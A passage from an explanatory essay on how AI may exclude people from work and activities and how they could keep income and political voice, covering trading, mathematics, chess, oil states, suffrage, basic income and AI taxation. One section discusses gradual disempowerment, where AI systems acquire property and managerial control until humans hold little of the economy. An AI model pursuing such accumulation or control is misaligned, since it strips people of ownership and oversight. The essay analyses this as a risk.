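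Equitable Growth published the objection that doctors can't leave the diagnostic process because they decide afterwards whether a diagnosis was correct. Somebody does have to do that, but a few specialists might be enough for a whole country. Medicine would then remain open to people in principle, but with very few places for them.

### Trading faster than anyone can react

People can lose their place in financial markets even when no rule or lawsuit threatens them. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim studied two investments that follow the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price changes in Chicago, the New York price is briefly out of date, and whoever trades on it first makes an almost riskless profit. They found that the typical opportunity lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths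 in 2011.

A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a flash of light. She is free to place an order when traders race for the same profit, but the profit will be gone before her order arrives. Most firms that use computers lose these races too. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) studied races on the London Stock Exchange and found that they most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and that six firms won more than 80 per cent of them.

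People are completely shut out of these races, but the races are a very narrow activity, and few people outside the industry ever wanted to take part in them. People can still pick shares to hold for years. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost investors about 0.005 per cent of what they trade, or 50p on £10,000.

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders and match them in frequent auctions, perhaps every tenth of a second, so that a trader gains almost nothing from being a millionth of a second faster. This would make the market fairer to slower computers, but people still couldn't compete unless the auctions were many seconds apart. Regulators could require such long gaps, but they would need a better reason than letting people compete on speed.

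### Mathematics that people can't keep up with

Mathematicians care much more about taking part. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written largely by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

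Checking the results takes far longer. An expert who spent one week on each manuscript would need 14 years to check them all, and for some problems only a handful of people have the right expertise. Errors surfaced almost at once. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign in one manuscript invalidated its argument and two other manuscripts that relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

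Computers can do part of the checking, because they can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable but worries about serious errors in the proofs without a Lean version.

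A successful Lean check shows only that the code is sound, so somebody must also confirm that the code matches the paper. OpenAI's best-known result, published in September, is a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the code for this result differs from the paper, though Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. Mathematicians may therefore have good reason to believe the result without having a verified proof they can read.

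Some of the papers are hard for anyone to read. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee writes that a senior colleague looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin".

People have also lost their own projects because of the release. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University thinks it wiped out the entire research programmes of many young mathematicians, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. A student who has spent three years on a problem may still finish her proof after someone else solves it, but the proof may no longer earn her a job. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, warns in a passage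 quoted by Willison (2026) that even a rumour of someone's work on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. He fears that researchers will protect themselves by keeping promising ideas secret, which would shut them out of one another's work.

Mathematicians disagree about how bad this is. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that one result, on the Riemann hypothesis, would have won a person "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics, which has about 750 members, rejected the release and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Before the release, 25 leading mathematicians had argued in an open letter, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that mass-produced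 answers could destroy "fertile ground" for new ideas.

If the letter is right about the purpose of mathematics, a proof that nobody understands is unfinished, and people still have plenty to do. They can simplify the machine's arguments and look for new questions in them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that a result the company's AI produced in May has already inspired further work. So far, AI has solved many of mathematicians' problems without shutting them out of the subject. But a machine that can settle such hard questions will probably learn to write readable papers too, and it might then take over the work of explaining.

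### Tools for selected people

Mathematicians also can't use the model that wrote the manuscripts. According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, an independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted had warned that research with unreleased models risks creating a two-tier system in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. Outsiders sometimes can't see the results either. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that a central theory in particle physics is mathematically sound, but Hindustan Times reported that the company was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

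OpenAI restricts access more deliberately in computer security. In September 2026, it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the top level on the company's scale of cyber danger. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

A freelancer might make her living by finding security flaws in companies' software. Companies usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. If a selected tester runs the full version of Astra on the same software first, there may be nothing left for the freelancer to find. She would keep her skill and could still search, but she could no longer earn anything from it.

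In this case, a company decides who may compete. It has a serious reason to limit access, because someone who can find and repair a flaw can also use it to break in, and giving everyone the full version could harm far more people than it helped. Medicine similarly restricts powerful drugs to licensed doctors. But a medical student knows which exams she has to pass, and she can appeal if the authorities refuse her a licence. A freelancer whom OpenAI turns down may have no way to appeal. OpenAI has said that it plans to widen access, so her exclusion could be temporary.

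### A website for machines

Moltbook, a discussion site that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026, was designed so that AI agents could post, comment and vote, but people could only watch. The agents invented a religion and discussed whether they were conscious. By the site's own count, it soon had 1.5 million agents.

Moltbook had no button for people to reply to an agent's post, but a person could tell her own agent what to write or submit the reply herself with a few lines of code. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook could not check whether an account belonged to an AI, and that the 1.5 million agents had only about 17,000 owners. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to separate agents running on a regular schedule from those that people were probably prompting. None of the viral episodes Li examined clearly began with an agent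 acting alone.

Moltbook, a site for AI agents, was poor at keeping people out, and those it did exclude could discuss the same posts elsewhere. Exclusion from such a site would matter more if agents used it to make decisions that affect people. For example, if landlords' and tenants' agents settled rents there, a tenant without an agent might have nowhere to bargain. Moltbook is weak evidence that this will happen, since its agents mostly talked.

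### Chess and Go after the machines won

Board games offer the best evidence that people can keep doing an activity after machines surpass them at it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a free program on a phone can now beat any grandmaster. Yet Chess.com, the largest chess site, had more than 200 million registered accounts by 2025. Many of those accounts belong to people who rarely play, but chess clearly remains popular. One of its biggest booms came in 2020, during the pandemic. Programs may even have helped, since beginners can learn from them at any time and spectators can use them to see who is ahead.

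The record on earnings is less clear. The prize fund for the world championship match was $3 million in 1990 and $2.5 million in 2024, about a third as much after inflation. But the fund had already dropped to about $1.5 million by 1995, two years before Deep Blue's victory, so the machines can't have caused that drop.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, by four games to one in 2016. He retired three years later, saying that even if he became the best human player, there was an entity he couldn't defeat. He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason. He could still play, but the game had lost the meaning that being the best had given it, a loss that resembles Danaher and Nyholm's achievement gap.

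Other players carried on. In 2023, South Korea's top player, Shin Jin-seo, won more than 1.4 billion won (over $1 million) in prize money, slightly more than Lee won in his best year, without adjusting for inflation. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and found that the professionals played markedly better and tried more new moves after AI overtook them.

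Teams of people and computers fared worse. Kasparov played the first well-known match between such teams in 1998, and in 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that included computer-assisted grandmasters. Many people took this as a model for the future of work, but the programs kept improving until a human partner had little to add. Correspondence chess still lets players consult programs, and nearly every top-level game ends in a draw. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that adding a person to an AI improves results mainly at tasks the person does better than the AI.

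Human chess survived partly because organisers ban machines from human tournaments and search players for hidden devices. People can also enjoy an opening just as much after a machine has played it, whereas a security flaw or an out-of-date share price rewards only the first to exploit it. Bad chess doesn't endanger bystanders, so there is no safety argument for stopping people from playing. Chess and Go are therefore encouraging evidence about sport, music and hobbies, where people value the activity itself. They are much less encouraging for radiologists, whose patients mainly want the right diagnosis.

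### Laws that reserve work for people

Legislatures can exclude AI from an activity, as chess organisers do. A law that Illinois passed in August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy in the state. They may use AI for office work such as scheduling and notes, but not to make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Another Illinois law from the same year bars community colleges from using AI as the only teacher of a course.

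The therapy law protects therapists' role better than their income. People in Illinois can still discuss their problems with a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy. If enough of them prefer that, therapists might keep their exclusive right to practise but have few clients. If AI therapy turns out to work, the law may also leave people who can't afford a human therapist without treatment.

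In 2026, a narrower California law banned employers from firing people based solely on an AI's decision, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill. A manager must make the decision, which helps the worker only if the manager really considers her case. A company can still replace her with software, as long as a person decides to do it.

### What a legislature could undo

The table separates the exclusions that have already happened from those that writers have only predicted or proposed.

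| How people are shut out | Evidence by late 2026 | What a legislature could do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety law, as in driving | Proposed; no American state has done it | Repeal the ban |
| Liability, as in diagnosis | Predicted from existing law | Change the standard of care |
| Speed, as in trading | Observed for two decades, in a narrow activity | Order slower auctions |
| Volume and difficulty, as in mathematics | Partly observed; people have lost problems but can still do research | Pay for checking and require companies to publish their methods |
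| Restricted tools, as in computer security | Observed; may be temporary | Set fair rules for access |
| Venues for machines only, as on Moltbook | Observed, but easy to get round | Require access for people where decisions affect them |

Exclusions created by law would be the easiest to reverse, at least in principle. If Parliament had banned people from driving, for example, it could quickly make driving legal again. Exclusion from mathematics would be the hardest to reverse, because no law can make a solved problem unsolved or help someone follow an argument that is beyond their ability.

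Even if a decision to shut people out were easy to reverse, they could return to the activity only if they had kept the skill. If a country stopped training radiologists for 20 years, changing its malpractice law would give doctors back the right to diagnose, but hardly anyone would be left who could do it or teach it. Reserving a role for people can therefore be useful even while machines do most of the work, because it keeps some people in practice. Lawmakers would also need a reason to act for the people who had been shut out, who might by then have little money or influence.

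## Can people keep income and political power without work?

Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, argue that governments look after people partly because they need people's work. People who no longer work would have to rely on their property, legal entitlements and votes. No country has tried this with its whole population, but some governments are already funded by oil instead of their citizens' taxes, and many people already live without working.

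### Oil money and democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and religion. He suggested that a government with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for a larger security force. Oil also brings in money without moving people into the kinds of jobs where they learn to organise. The same could happen under a government that lived on taxes from AI companies.

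However, oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways besides oil. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before anyone found oil there, so comparing it with Denmark is weak evidence of oil's effect. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) therefore compared each country with its own past, using records from 1800 to 2006, and found no systematic tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil or minerals.

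Ross defended his view in a paper with Jørgen Juel Andersen. They argued that oil began to hold back democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over the profits that foreign companies had been keeping, and that averaging over a long period hides this change. If they are right, the political danger depends on whether the state itself collects the money.

*Resource windfalls, political regimes*, a study by Caselli and Andrea Tesei, examines how a country's politics changes when the world price of its main export rises. Few countries can influence that price, so their politics is unlikely to have caused the rise. Windfalls had little or no effect in democracies such as Norway or in very stable autocracies such as Saudi Arabia, but they made less stable autocracies more autocratic.

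Oil is therefore fairly good evidence that easy revenue helps an insecure dictator stay in power, and poor evidence that it turns a democracy into a dictatorship. That is encouraging for existing democracies. But oil is only loosely comparable to AI, because every oil state still needs people to serve as soldiers, police and officials, and AI might do those jobs too.

People can also have income without political power. Citizens of Qatar can't vote out their rulers, but they pay no income tax and get generous public services, even though the economy needs little of their labor. Foreigners do most of the work, yet they receive far less and have little power.

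### Why people got the vote

According to the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century because they feared revolution. They could have promised the poor more money instead, but then broken that promise once the threat had passed. Extending the vote was more credible because it gave workers a lasting say over taxes and spending. By the same logic, people could rely on a basic income from the owners of AI only to the extent that they had the power to keep it.

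There are rival explanations for why elites extended the vote. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that much of the British elite wanted a larger electorate because politicians would then have to offer clean water and sewers instead of favours to a few supporters. Other scholars emphasise competition between parties, or governments' need for soldiers in mass wars. The British Reform Act of 1867 fits more than one of these accounts. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives roughly doubled the electorate, partly to outdo the Liberals, and a crowd demanding reform had torn down the railings of Hyde Park the year before.

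Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the revolution theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938 and found that reform was more likely after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. Adam Przeworski's worldwide history of the vote also suggests that fear of unrest explains much of why poorer men got the vote. He thinks women got it mainly because parties expected to gain from it.

If fear of revolt was the main reason, AI that could police crowds would remove that reason. Competition between parties could survive automation, because parties would still need votes to win, whether or not voters had jobs. The evidence supports both explanations, so it doesn't show that democracy would collapse without workers' bargaining power.

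Being needed as workers does not guarantee that people keep the vote, either. Louisiana had more than 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896. The state then introduced new literacy, property and ancestry rules, and by 1904 it had fewer than 1,500, even though its landowners still needed Black farm workers.

### Pensioners, Norway and Alaska

Pensioners are the most familiar example of people with political power but no job. In the 2024 American presidential election, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with fewer than half of those aged 18 to 24. In 2024, the British government announced that it would stop paying a winter heating allowance to about ten million pensioners. Less than a year later, after a public outcry, it restored the allowance to most of them.

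These pensioners could not have gone on strike, but they had allies who could, since most workers have older relatives and expect to retire. Many people also feel that pensioners have earned their pensions. People who had never worked would lack that claim, and if nobody worked, they would have no working allies either. They would, however, make up almost the whole population.

Votes protect pensioners less well when the money comes from abroad. After 2010, Greek governments cut pensions repeatedly because the foreign lenders keeping the state solvent insisted that it spend less. Greek pensioners had no vote over those lenders, only over their own government. A country that depended on payments from foreign AI companies might have the same problem.

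Norway's government invests its oil money in a fund that owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares and is worth roughly $2 trillion, or about $350,000 for each Norwegian. Under a political guideline, the government should spend only about 3 per cent of the fund each year, or a little over $10,000 per person. The money goes into the national budget rather than directly to citizens. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a writer who thinks the best outcome of AI would be like "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway".

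Norway's oil fund shows that voters can leave a very large sum alone for decades. But Norway was a democracy with honest officials long before it found oil, and its people still work and pay taxes. The fund's shares are also valuable because people in other countries work and buy things. A fund of AI shares would depend on machines and on governments willing to respect its ownership.

Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from the investment earnings of a fund built on oil revenue. The payments began in 1982, and politicians long treated them as untouchable. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature must approve it annually. Dividends have since ranged from just under $1,000 to almost $3,300. The state constitution bars politicians from spending the fund's principal but doesn't guarantee anyone a dividend.

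### Three households

Most people have no fund like Norway's, and what they own varies enormously. The economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutton, argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that AI would make these differences much more important.

In the past, owners who bought more machines also needed more people to run them. This raised wages and meant that extra machines earned less than earlier ones, which limited income inequality. Trammell and Patel think this limit disappears once machines can run machines, because owners can then keep adding them without running short of workers. They expect almost all income to go to capital eventually.

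Suppose three American households each earn $60,000 a year in wages. One has no shares, one has $100,000 in shares and one has $5 million. Wages then fall to zero, and the yearly return on shares rises from 5 to 20 per cent. The table shows each household's income if prices and holdings stay the same.

| Shares owned | Wages $60,000, return 5% | Wages $30,000, return 10% | No wages, return 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
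| None | $60,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $65,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| $5 million | $310,000 | $530,000 | $1,000,000 |

The middle household earns four times as much on its savings as before but loses more than two-thirds of its income. The prices of the things it buys would have to fall by 69 per cent to make up for the loss. The richest household's income rises from about five times the middle household's to 50 times.

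The gap then keeps growing, because the middle household has to spend all of its $20,000. If the richest household spends $200,000 a year at first and increases its spending in proportion to its wealth, its shares will be worth about $22 million after ten years and bring in $4.4 million a year, 220 times the middle household's income.

Real holdings are about as unequal as in this example. According to Trammell and Patel, 42 per cent of Americans own no shares, while the wealthiest tenth of households own 93 per cent of the public shares that households hold. Poorer families often have much of their wealth in a home, which saves them rent but earns nothing from automation. The fastest-growing AI companies may also stay private for years, which would keep small investors from buying their shares. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now.

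Inequality between countries might grow too. Poor countries have been catching up by giving their workers better equipment. If equipment can run without workers, a country with many people and little capital loses this way of catching up.

Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to reach a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has all of it. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. But their argument is conditional and has no date, and they have since clarified that wages could stay high even if labour became unnecessary. The zero wages in the table are therefore an extreme case.

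### Would capital take everything?

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that this would happen only if people had no advantage over machines at any task, not even a comparative one, or if capital kept growing faster than labour for ever.

Capital keeps growing only while new machines earn enough to justify building them. If AI chips lose 30 per cent of their value each year because better ones appear, and savers want a 3 per cent return, each new chip has to earn at least 33 per cent a year. For capital to keep growing, new chips must still earn that much when the world has a thousand times as many. Albrecht thinks it quite possible that capital's share of income would rise to 70 or 80 per cent and then stop.

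That is a good objection to the claim that all income would go to the owners of capital. But households with no shares would still have reason to worry, because workers' share of income would be far below today's and some people might find no work at all.

Albrecht also attacks the remedy Trammell and Patel propose, a high, progressive tax on capital in every country, which they consider essentially the only way to contain inequality. If savers insist on earning 4 per cent after tax, and returns are taxed at 20 per cent, an investment has to earn 5 per cent before tax, so nobody builds the machines that would earn 4.5. Workers then have less equipment, produce less and earn less. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing it.

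This danger is greatest while most people still live on wages. Once wages are a small part of income, workers have less to lose from slower growth and more to gain from the money the tax raises. In the model from *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, the best long-run policy taxes capital more heavily than labour and gives the difference to workers. Albrecht's argument therefore supports raising such a tax gradually more than it supports ruling it out.

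### Owning machines and controlling them

In the example, the richest household still owns the machines. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that even the rich would stay in charge. Millidge asks why Europe's landed aristocrats, whom Kulveit and colleagues also mention, lost most of their power within 200 years although they had the capital to build factories and railways themselves.

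One reason is that the new wealth came from new industries. A landowner knew what a field would yield but had little idea what a cotton mill could earn, so mill owners kept much of the profit. He could not have solved this by spreading his investments widely, because many of the best businesses were new and didn't need much of his money. Today's index funds likewise miss most young companies.

Small losses also add up. Suppose AI systems can own property and gain 1 per cent of people's remaining share of the economy each time new industries replace old ones. People would keep 37 per cent after 100 such rounds. If AI systems gained half each time, people would keep about 3 per cent after five rounds. Fast growth would make these rounds more frequent.

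Millidge adds that owners often have little control even over what they own. Shareholders rarely know as much about a company as its managers do, and they would know even less if the managers were AI systems that worked faster and understood more. *How to Count AIs* proposes the Algorithmic Corporation, a company run by AI systems but required to have an identifiable human owner. The profits would still go to people, but the owner might understand little about how her company works.

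The argument about leakage is weaker than the one about managers. The mill owners who replaced the aristocrats could own property because the law already let them. AI systems can't legally own anything today, and legislators could keep it that way, though AI systems might get around the law by having people hold property for them. Millidge himself sees little commercial reason to build AI that pursues its own long-term goals, and he wants people to prevent AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves.

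He also thinks people could live much better than they do now while their share of the economy shrinks towards nothing. The aristocrats are again a fair comparison, since some of their descendants are still very rich. Whether a few families or the machines own everything may hardly matter to a household with no shares, but it would matter to humanity as a whole. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an early version of the intelligence-curse argument, also focuses mainly on humanity as a whole.

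### Basic income

A basic income would protect the poorest household's income but give it no ownership. Suppose a town has 100 households like those in the table: 42 with no shares, 48 with $100,000 in shares and ten with $5 million. After wages fall to zero, a 30 per cent tax on returns would pay every household about $32,900 a year. The middle household would have about $46,900 and the richest about $733,000. The tax could feed and house everyone with less than a third of the owners' income, provided the owners stayed in town and kept investing.

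*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a survey of proposed remedies, notes that no country has a permanent universal basic income. Short trials can't show whether voters and owners of capital would keep paying for one for decades. A government could also erode a basic income without voting to abolish it. If it fixed the payment at $32,900 while the economy doubled in size, everyone without shares would fall behind. Growiec and colleagues therefore want to link the payment to income from capital, but they expect the owners to lobby against that.

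Voters could also come to regret accepting the payment as part of a bargain. People who depend on a single monthly payment from the government may be afraid to oppose the government, especially if officials can stop payments to individuals. An unconditional payment guaranteed to everyone by law is safer in this respect than one that a benefits office can refuse.

### Shares for everyone

Giving people a stake in the companies that own the machines, which Growiec and colleagues call universal basic capital, would protect both income and ownership. Each person's payments would rise automatically as the companies grew, and the government wouldn't have to collect a tax from reluctant owners every year.

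They add that people must not be able to sell their stakes. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people were short of money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of Russian industry. But a share that its owner can't sell or vote is much like a basic income.

If a public fund owned a third of every AI company, its managers could have a large say in what those companies built by voting its shares. This would give citizens some control over AI through their government, but it would also give a bad government that control. Holding the shares in separate accounts for each citizen would spread the power more widely, though most people would probably let an adviser, perhaps an AI system, vote for them.

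Governments can also take what people own. In 2010, Hungary's government told members of private pension funds that they would lose future state pension rights unless they moved their savings to the state. Nearly all of the three million members moved them. Hungary still had working courts and elections, but they did not stop the transfer.

### Taxing AI or its owners

These schemes need funding, and capital is easier to move than people. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If he earns 5 per cent a year and reinvests all his profits in the other country, it will hold twice as much of his capital as the first after around a decade. If he earns 100 per cent, this will take a year at most. Robot factories would also be easier to build wherever taxes were lowest, because they wouldn't need local workers.

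Countries that import AI face the further problem of taxing profits that go abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country like Britain that pays foreign companies for AI. Their profit leaves as a licence fee, which taxes on local companies, robots and computing mostly miss. The country can reach it by taxing the fee as it crosses the border, or by taxing the companies' sales in the country. In the model, this profit is about an eighth of output, and foreigners eventually own about 70 per cent of the country's capital if nothing stops them. These figures depend on Wossnig's assumptions, but owning AI does differ from renting it, because the United States could tax its AI companies at home and most countries couldn't.

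Several Americans have proposed taxing each token, the small unit of text in which companies measure AI use. The writer Dave Friedman objects, in Wossnig's account, that companies decide how to divide text into tokens and could make the units larger. He also says token prices fall about 200-fold a year, so a fixed tax that began at 1 per cent of the price would be 200 per cent a year later. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, has proposed a 10 per cent surcharge on what customers pay, which avoids both problems but would still give customers a reason to use foreign models.

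*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI makes sense once office workers consider moving to manual jobs. Growiec and colleagues doubt that a tax on AI software could raise enough money in the long run. They expect software to become abundant, while the chips and robots it runs on stay scarce and earn nearly all the income. Land is harder to hide and can't be moved, but Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income. A tax on them could help support the poor but couldn't stop the gap between the second and third households from growing.

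### What a constitution could guarantee

All of these schemes depend on people keeping a political voice. A constitution can make the vote, or a share of AI income, harder to take away. Ordinary laws give less protection than people often assume. In 1960 the US Supreme Court ruled that workers who had paid into Social Security had no property right to their pensions, so Congress could change them.

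Sahoo suggests constitutional limits on what governments may hand over to AI. Some important decisions would require human deliberation, partly so that people stay able to make them, and institutions that plan for the long term would have protected budgets. But requiring human deliberation would achieve little if officials signed whatever the AI produced, like the doctors who approved diagnoses without looking.

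A constitution also needs people who will enforce it. Officials and police can refuse to help a president who ignores the courts, but AI systems that replaced them might not. A rule that government AI must refuse illegal orders might therefore protect voters more than another promise of income.

Trammell and Patel suggest that people who aren't needed to produce anything might still be able to demand a share by threatening to destroy things. A commenter on their essay, who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that weapons such as engineered viruses threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines. A government that feared its citizens would also have a reason to watch and control them. The reply is convincing, and a political system that depended on threats of mass murder would be bad even if it worked.

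But Trammell and Patel give a reason to expect redistribution while democracy lasts. Today, high taxes may discourage people from working hard or starting companies. If machines did the work, this objection to high taxes would be much weaker, and voters may think people deserve inherited robots less than a salary.

### The economists' letter

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers published an open letter about AI's effect on the economy. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that 16 of them had won a Nobel prize, and that executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. Stanford University's digital economy lab organised the letter.

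The signatories of the four-sentence letter think AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, in far less time. They mention the risk of large-scale job losses and the opportunity for big gains in living standards. They want leaders to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

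The signatories don't endorse a basic income, a public fund or any particular tax, which probably helped so many economists to agree. Their stated aim is closer to Acemoglu's pro-worker AI, which would complement people and so leave them with work to bargain with. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed, said separately that societies should make "collective, democratic choices" instead of leaving the outcome to markets.

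The history of oil wealth and voting rights supports the call to act early, though it doesn't show which policy would work. Norway already had a working democracy when the oil money arrived. Voters who set up a fund or a tax while they still have jobs can strike if the government breaks its promise.
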